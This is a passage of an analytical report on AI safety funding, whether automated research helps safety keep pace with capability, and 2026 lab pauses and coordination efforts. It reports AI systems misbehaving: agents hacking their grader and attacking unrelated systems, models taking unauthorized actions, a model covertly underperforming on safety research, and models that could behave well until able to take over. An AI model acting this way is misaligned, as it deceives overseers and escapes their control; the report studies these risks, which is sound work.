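Jones then runs 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. With the baseline's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1% would not justify any spending.

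One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, well over 100 times what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and their argument does not rely on the welfare of distant generations.

The weakest part of Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which he has to guess. In his baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, a total of about $3 trillion, lowers the risk from 1% to only about 0.97%. Many alignment researchers would hope for a much larger reduction from much less money. The table shows that more effective research can either raise or lower the best amount to spend, because little spending is worthwhile when research hardly works and little is needed when it works very well.

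Safety research could be much cheaper than Jones assumes and still be underfunded. Suppose $3 billion a year for ten years would remove 63% of the removable risk. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend would then be about 0.09% of GDP, or $26 billion a year. This is a tiny fraction of his headline figure, but about 14 times the philanthropic total for 2026. It is probably also more than the labs and philanthropists spend together, although the labs publish too little to be sure.

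### Whether the field could use more money

A common objection is that the field could not spend much more money well. It has only a few thousand people, and new researchers need training and supervision from experienced ones. A sudden increase in funding might mostly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects.

Growth so far suggests that organisations can expand quickly, though not without limit. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). At Coefficient Giving, three people handled $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025. A grantmaker there reported that his team had tripled in size in a year and roughly tripled its grants. He said the impact per dollar stayed about the same, even among the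 weakest grants. If he is right, there were enough projects worth funding but too few people to assess them. But he was judging his own team's choices, and it takes years to see whether research was useful.

Even at this speed, the field could not soon spend the amounts in Jones's model. If it has 3,000 people and doubles every year, it will have 12,000 after two years. At $1 million a year each, they would cost $12 billion, or 4% of the $300 billion that 1% of GDP would provide. If superintelligence is only two years away, most of that money would arrive too late to train more people.

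The objection is weaker for the labs than for philanthropists. A lab already employs thousands of people who know how to train and study large models, and it can move some of them to safety within weeks and reassign chips immediately. Moving 5% of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count would add 550 people to safety work, more than doubling the number who do it now. Some would need time to learn the subject and others would be unwilling to switch, but the labs would not have to wait for universities to produce new graduates.

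A country can also spend on safety without hiring researchers. The 4% of output in Jones's comparison with COVID-19 was mostly economic activity people gave up to avoid infection. By the same reasoning, the income a country forgoes by developing AI more slowly counts as spending on safety. The field's size does not limit this spending, which gives safety research more calendar time, something money cannot otherwise supply.

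### What a low ratio shows

A safety share of 3% or 6% does not by itself show that safety research is underfunded. Capability research is expensive because it uses enormous amounts of computing power. If training chips got cheaper, safety's share of spending could rise, but that would not show that the lab had become safer. A lab that spent a third of its budget on safety could still be spending too little if alignment is very hard, or wasting money if its methods could not work.

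A better test is what the next dollar would achieve, and for whom. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The United States should therefore be willing to spend another $1 billion on safety research if that lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than about three in 10 million. A company worth $1 trillion that cares only about its own value would need a reduction of one in 1,000. Suppose a $1 billion project lowers the risk by one in 100,000. It would be worth $34 billion to the country but only $10 million to the company, so the company would turn it down.

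The argument that safety research is underfunded depends on this gap, and on whether projects of that kind exist. Nobody has measured how much any safety project reduces the risk of extinction. Those who think alignment is nearly solved, or that present methods are hopeless, could reasonably doubt that more money for the same work would help. Faster racing could also cancel part of the benefit, as it does in Gan's model. But a billion dollars of research would pass the country's test even if it achieved very little, and private rewards are weakest for research on aligning superintelligence. This research therefore probably gets too little money, although we can't tell from the ratios how large the shortfall is.

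## Whether automated research speeds up safety as much as capability

If labs have too few safety researchers, AI systems might do much of the work instead. Baig, Joren and Benton argue in *TASTE* that if AI progress becomes fast enough, labs may have to automate safety research to keep pace with the risks. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, and Pachocki still wants to build one. But the same systems also speed up capability research, so dangerous systems arrive sooner and researchers have less time to prepare.

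Suppose that, without automation, capability research would take 24 months to produce a dangerous system. Automation then makes capability research *a* times as fast and safety research *b* times as fast. The dangerous system arrives after 24/*a* months, and by then safety research has made 24*b*/*a* months' worth of progress at its old pace. Automation therefore multiplies the safety progress made before the system arrives by *b*/*a*. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 2, the system arrives after six months and safety research has made 12 months' worth of progress, half of what it would have made without automation, even though it is going twice as fast. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, it makes twice as much progress as it would have without automation. The ratio depends on how good AI is at each kind of research and on how labs divide AI labour between them.

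### How much faster capability research has become

The most detailed evidence on *a* comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would put *a* at about 1.8.

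The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

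Researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a rough derivation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She explains that capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. For example, if growth in training compute normally supplies half of the progress and does not speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

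Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers today would need to work perhaps ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

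Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, which suggests an *a* close to 1. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. If the labs do differ this much, the fastest one matters most, because it determines when the first dangerous system arrives.

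*a* may also keep rising. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. A longer time horizon lets researchers hand over larger pieces of work, though it does not translate directly into faster research.

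### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

For one kind of safety research, *b* may already be high. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and code so they could build on each other's work.

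Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance each method closed, then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that failed to improve one of them would score zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

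The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

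The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. People may not be needed to guide the search, because agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

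The agents mostly used variations on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals relied on the same basic technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Reusing known methods works when the literature already contains a good approach, but it is less encouraging if aligning a superintelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet.

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model could help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for 60 hours of automated work, but the audit covered only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive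 extensive further training on other tasks.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Safety researchers also have to decide what to study, and models seem much worse at this. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers rated them, then revised their ratings after discussing disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently rated one well above the other. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

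Some of the models' mistakes may be easy to correct. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Even the final ratings show only which proposals researchers prefer, since nobody has carried out the research to see which ones would succeed.

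METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness could hold back even the work that agents do well, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed people to supply good benchmarks.

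Models do better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's derivation, this gain would speed up research by about 50%. Compared with the results of *TASTE*, this suggests that models can choose a good next experiment without being able to tell which research programme is worth starting.

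Poor judgment of that kind could limit capability research too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals that six models wrote from literature available in 2025 with the papers that researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The proposals involved similar tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches that the researchers pursued. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the real papers in their chance of success.

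A model may also do worse on safety research for reasons other than a lack of skill. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If every safety task suffered the same loss, an hour of the model's work would achieve about five eighths as much in safety research as in capability research.

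### Why success is easier to score in capability research

Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for success, so models improve fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Much capability research consists of programming, and a researcher can often measure whether a change makes training cheaper or improves a benchmark score.

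Some safety research has the same advantage. A program can count how often a jailbreak works on a model, or how often the model follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could also work on limiting the damage a misaligned AI can do and on making a model's reasoning easier to monitor, both of which have benchmarks.

Work on other safety questions has no reliable score. Researchers cannot yet test how a superintelligence will behave or check forecasts of the risks from systems that do not exist. People therefore still have to judge much of this work.

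That limits *b*. Suppose people have to do a share *u* of safety research. Even if AI does the rest instantly and all the safety researchers move to the people's share, safety research as a whole can go at most 1/*u* times as fast. It can keep up with capability research only if *u* is no more than 1/*a*.

| Speed-up of capability research (*a*) | Largest share of safety work that people can still do if safety is to keep up |
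|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

Waiting imposes a similar limit. In the earlier example of auditing and retraining, developers spent 24 of the 96 weeks watching new versions of the model at work. Even if AI did everything else instantly, *b* could not exceed 4. Capability researchers also have to wait for experiments, which helps explain why making the researchers ten times as fast might only double overall progress.

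### How safety research could keep up

Safety research may benefit more from extra labour than capability research does, because it usually needs less computing power. Suppose labour accounts for three quarters of progress in safety research, instead of half. Ten times as much labour would then make safety research about 5.6 times as fast. Cotra estimates that the same increase would only double the speed of capability research, so *b*/*a* would be 2.8. This assumes that AI is equally good at both kinds of research.

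If AI is worse at safety research than at capability research, labs can partly compensate by assigning more AI labour to safety. Suppose a lab has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 9,000 more. Suppose also, to be cautious, that both kinds of research speed up only with the square root of labour. The table shows the effect of giving safety a larger share of the AI labour.

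| Share of AI labour for safety | *a* | *b* | *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

Safety research gains a lot from a modest share of AI labour because it starts with so few people. If AI were only a fifth as useful for safety research as for capability research, the lab could keep *b* equal to *a* by giving safety about 36% of the AI labour. It could make this change quickly because it would not have to hire or retrain anyone. This is the best reason for optimism, since AI has to be able to do safety research but does not have to be as good at it as at capability research.

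A lab in a close race may be unwilling to raise safety's share of its AI labour from 10% to 50%, because this would slow its capability research by almost a quarter and a rival that kept its share at 10% could overtake it. Outsiders also know little about how labs divide their resources between capability and safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

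### Mistakes that nobody notices

More AI labour is useful only if people can tell whether its findings are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment could fail even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. The research might look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next system wrongly believing they had aligned it. Bowkis and colleagues think this danger is serious because many alignment research tasks are vaguely defined and hard to supervise.

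Checking the work more often may not help if the errors are systematic. Suppose each of three AI reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it 20% of the time, however many copies there are. This is a bigger problem for alignment research than for capability research, because the first clear sign of an alignment mistake could be a catastrophe, while a mistaken idea about capabilities usually shows up as a disappointing model.

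Greenblatt and his co-author pointed out that people limit *b* if they insist on understanding every important finding before accepting it. But if they trust the AI's conclusions instead, *b* might appear high when it is really much lower. This problem is the most serious argument against relying on automation, because assigning more AI labour to safety does not solve it.

Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, despite their encouraging results. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Failures that appear only during long tasks would take much longer to study. An agent can do up to 96 half-hour runs one after another in two days, but 96 three-day runs would take more than nine months. More chips would help only partly, because much of this work is serial.

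Optimists and pessimists can both accept that AI is good at fixing failures people already know how to measure. They disagree about how much of the danger comes from other failures. With *a* at about 2, as at Anthropic, safety research could keep up if AI reliably did half of the work. Nobody has shown that it can, and the required share rises with *a*.

### How to measure *b*

METR estimated *a* by tracking how quickly benchmark scores rose. A similar measure of *b* would have to include work that existing safety benchmarks leave out. The three measurements that Anthropic proposed in September cover how much of a lab's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the lab allocates its computing power, but not how quickly safety research is advancing.

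One direct test would be to train hidden flaws into models and randomly assign teams to find and fix them with or without AI. The flaws should be kinds that no public benchmark covers, and some should appear only during long tasks. If the teams with AI took a third as long, *b* would be about 3 for that kind of work. The organisers would know where the flaws were, so they could tell when a team had wrongly declared a model safe. They could measure *a* by giving similar teams the same AI and capability research problems.

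Researchers could also test themselves on real models. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the alignment failures of the next generation of models from information about the current one. A lab's safety researchers could similarly record, before each new model, which failures they expected and which they believed they had fixed. Outside evaluators could then study the model and count the serious failures the researchers had missed. Anthropic plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If researchers foresaw and fixed a steady or growing share of the failures while capability research sped up, safety research would probably be keeping pace.

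A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over could pass this second test. The first test could cover that danger if the organisers trained some models to behave well until they had an opportunity to do harm, and the teams had to identify them.

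## What developers have done when safety would cost them speed

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will give up little speed for safety unless the others do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for this in their safety policies. Even so, each briefly slowed down on its own more than once in 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at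 a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework attacked the clause.

Two developers that both followed these conditions could not lead each other to weaken their safeguards, because neither could do so first. The conditions give less protection against a third developer that ignores them. If such a company released a model that helps anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI could argue that a similar model of its own would add little to the overall risk. The argument is weaker for misalignment, since a second misaligned system could cause a disaster that the first had not.

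Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

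Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is close to the second criterion, so these two promises may already apply.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
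|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

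None of these covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation most of the modellers worry about. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not promise to. The promise to delay when clearly ahead would rarely apply, because the best American models are so close together. That promise also resembles Plan C, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety but does not let anyone overtake it.

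Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what a player in an assurance game would offer. The promise requires strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

There is a reasonable case for the new policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research institute, reports Anthropic's view that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. But the change also gives rivals less reassurance that Anthropic will be careful. In the two-lab example with *v* = 0.6, a lab is careful only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will be. An unconditional promise from one lab could help the other reach that level, while a conditional promise helps much less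 if the other lab already doubts that everyone will be careful. Anthropic gave up this reassurance before it had to, since it wrote in July that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

### The pauses of August to October

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. The episode became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the developer and a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cyber risk level in its framework.

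In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

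It also began to monitor far more of its models' activity, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If the number of chips were fixed, about 83 of every 100 would be left for the work being monitored. Unlike a pause, this part of the safety tax lasts as long as the monitoring does. But the restrictions did not keep Astra off the market for long, since OpenAI released it less than four weeks after the statement.

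Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, after its own models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but "neither is stopping".

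OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This broader pause covered all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has since run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning. That would make holding back training for safety a routine step rather than an emergency measure, although OpenAI was still working on the rules.

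Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A rival cannot plan around a pause it learns about only afterwards, and it has no reason to expect another.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

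On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

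Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model for safety research immediately, so for two weeks safety researchers have a better tool than capability researchers do. The amount of capability research lost depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make that research 20% faster than the old model does, the wait loses the equivalent of 2.8 days' research at the old pace.

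The table compares the main steps with a three-month lead over an American rival and the average seven-month lead over China.

| Step | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 15% | 7% |
| OpenAI's September–October pause | 11 days | 12% | 5% |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% | At least 20% |
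| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capability research | 14 days per model | 15% | 7% |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put American companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

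But a six-week delay to one stage of one model delays Anthropic's overall progress by less than six weeks, because its other research continues and it can use the results when pretraining starts. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, although he and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. Under Gan's assumptions about the contest, arriving six weeks after two equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 31%. Arriving two or three days late would lower it by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

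The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Anthropic's decision to move staff may matter more than either delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In March, Olson had counted about 373 safety staff across four leading labs. Not all of the new jobs are in alignment research, but the transfers are large for the field, and they slow capability research as well as speeding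 up safety work.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays releasing a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for its own research, so the delay slows the race less than an equal delay in training would.

### Critics and the companies' answer

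Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is so short that it is almost worthless. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the waits would add 84 days. His estimate is generous because he assumes no progress during the waits, whereas Anthropic would carry on with its older model. He believes that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

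Others want Anthropic to stop altogether. Häggström supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He writes that the blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and that Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top on safety, which pushes its rivals to compete on both speed and safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off while even the best company's safety is inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others from second place, which weakens the case for going as fast as the leader.

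Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that it has great benefits and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely. He also says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but says that it sometimes does not and sometimes has little choice.

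The main disagreement is over what would happen if Anthropic dropped out of the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended the company with hypothetical numbers, giving an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic does the work quickly and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if it drops out. But if its presence makes everyone go faster, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about seven percentage points, whichever company wins, the world would be better off without it. Nobody has measured that effect, but it is harder for Anthropic to dismiss now that METR has found the company improving its models about twice as fast as before.

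### Asking for a common rule

Many people at these companies have asked for outside help to slow down. OpenAI argued in a June 2026 report that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Both positions imply that a company should not have to decide the pace by itself.

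The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

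They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a pause, but did not ask for a pause itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

This is good evidence of how insiders see the race, because they know its pressures first-hand and their employers had little to gain from some of them saying so. But signing requires nothing of the signatory's company. Someone who wanted to keep racing could still sign, expecting governments to take years to act.

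In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators immediately, but Amodei left the limits on speed to coordination.

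At a company meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In public, he backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards while listing an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

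On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass them. The article also reports OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

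### Suspicion of the companies' motives

Some people see these proposals as self-serving. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's regulatory ideas would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The economic argument is that a fixed cost hurts small companies more. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would consume half the budget of a start-up with $100 million, but would equal only about 0.1% of Anthropic's current computing bill. A joint slowdown could also help the leading companies by making them harder to overtake.

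Anthropic says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Its own delay is also hard to explain as an attack on competitors, since it didn't restrict any other company. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit it, so suspicion about its motives is more a reason to look closely at each rule than to reject them all.

In June, the Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised the idea of government review before companies release their models, even under a voluntary programme, because such review would give a national security apparatus influence over information technology. A government that gained power to slow AI for safety might use that power for other purposes.

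American officials also doubt that China would join a pause, as Treasury Secretary Bessent argued in September. Chinese observers are distrustful too. An academic analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not an official reply, describes Anthropic's safety limits as "a carefully constructed protective layer" around its work for the American military. Amodei's plan would ask China to accept a slower pace while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, and Chinese officials could easily see that as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The governments have made a little progress on communication, and Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not slow AI development in either country.

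### The White House Accord

The closest thing the United States has to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.

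These steps concern oversight and do not limit the computing power a company can use for capability research or require it to wait between models. A company could keep every promise with a December deadline by hiring a safety team and an auditor on time, and still develop models as fast as it can. None of the six companies is Chinese.

The Accord could still make a later agreement easier, because auditors might give companies the evidence about each other that they need to coordinate their pace. That depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

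### Competition, incidents or good business

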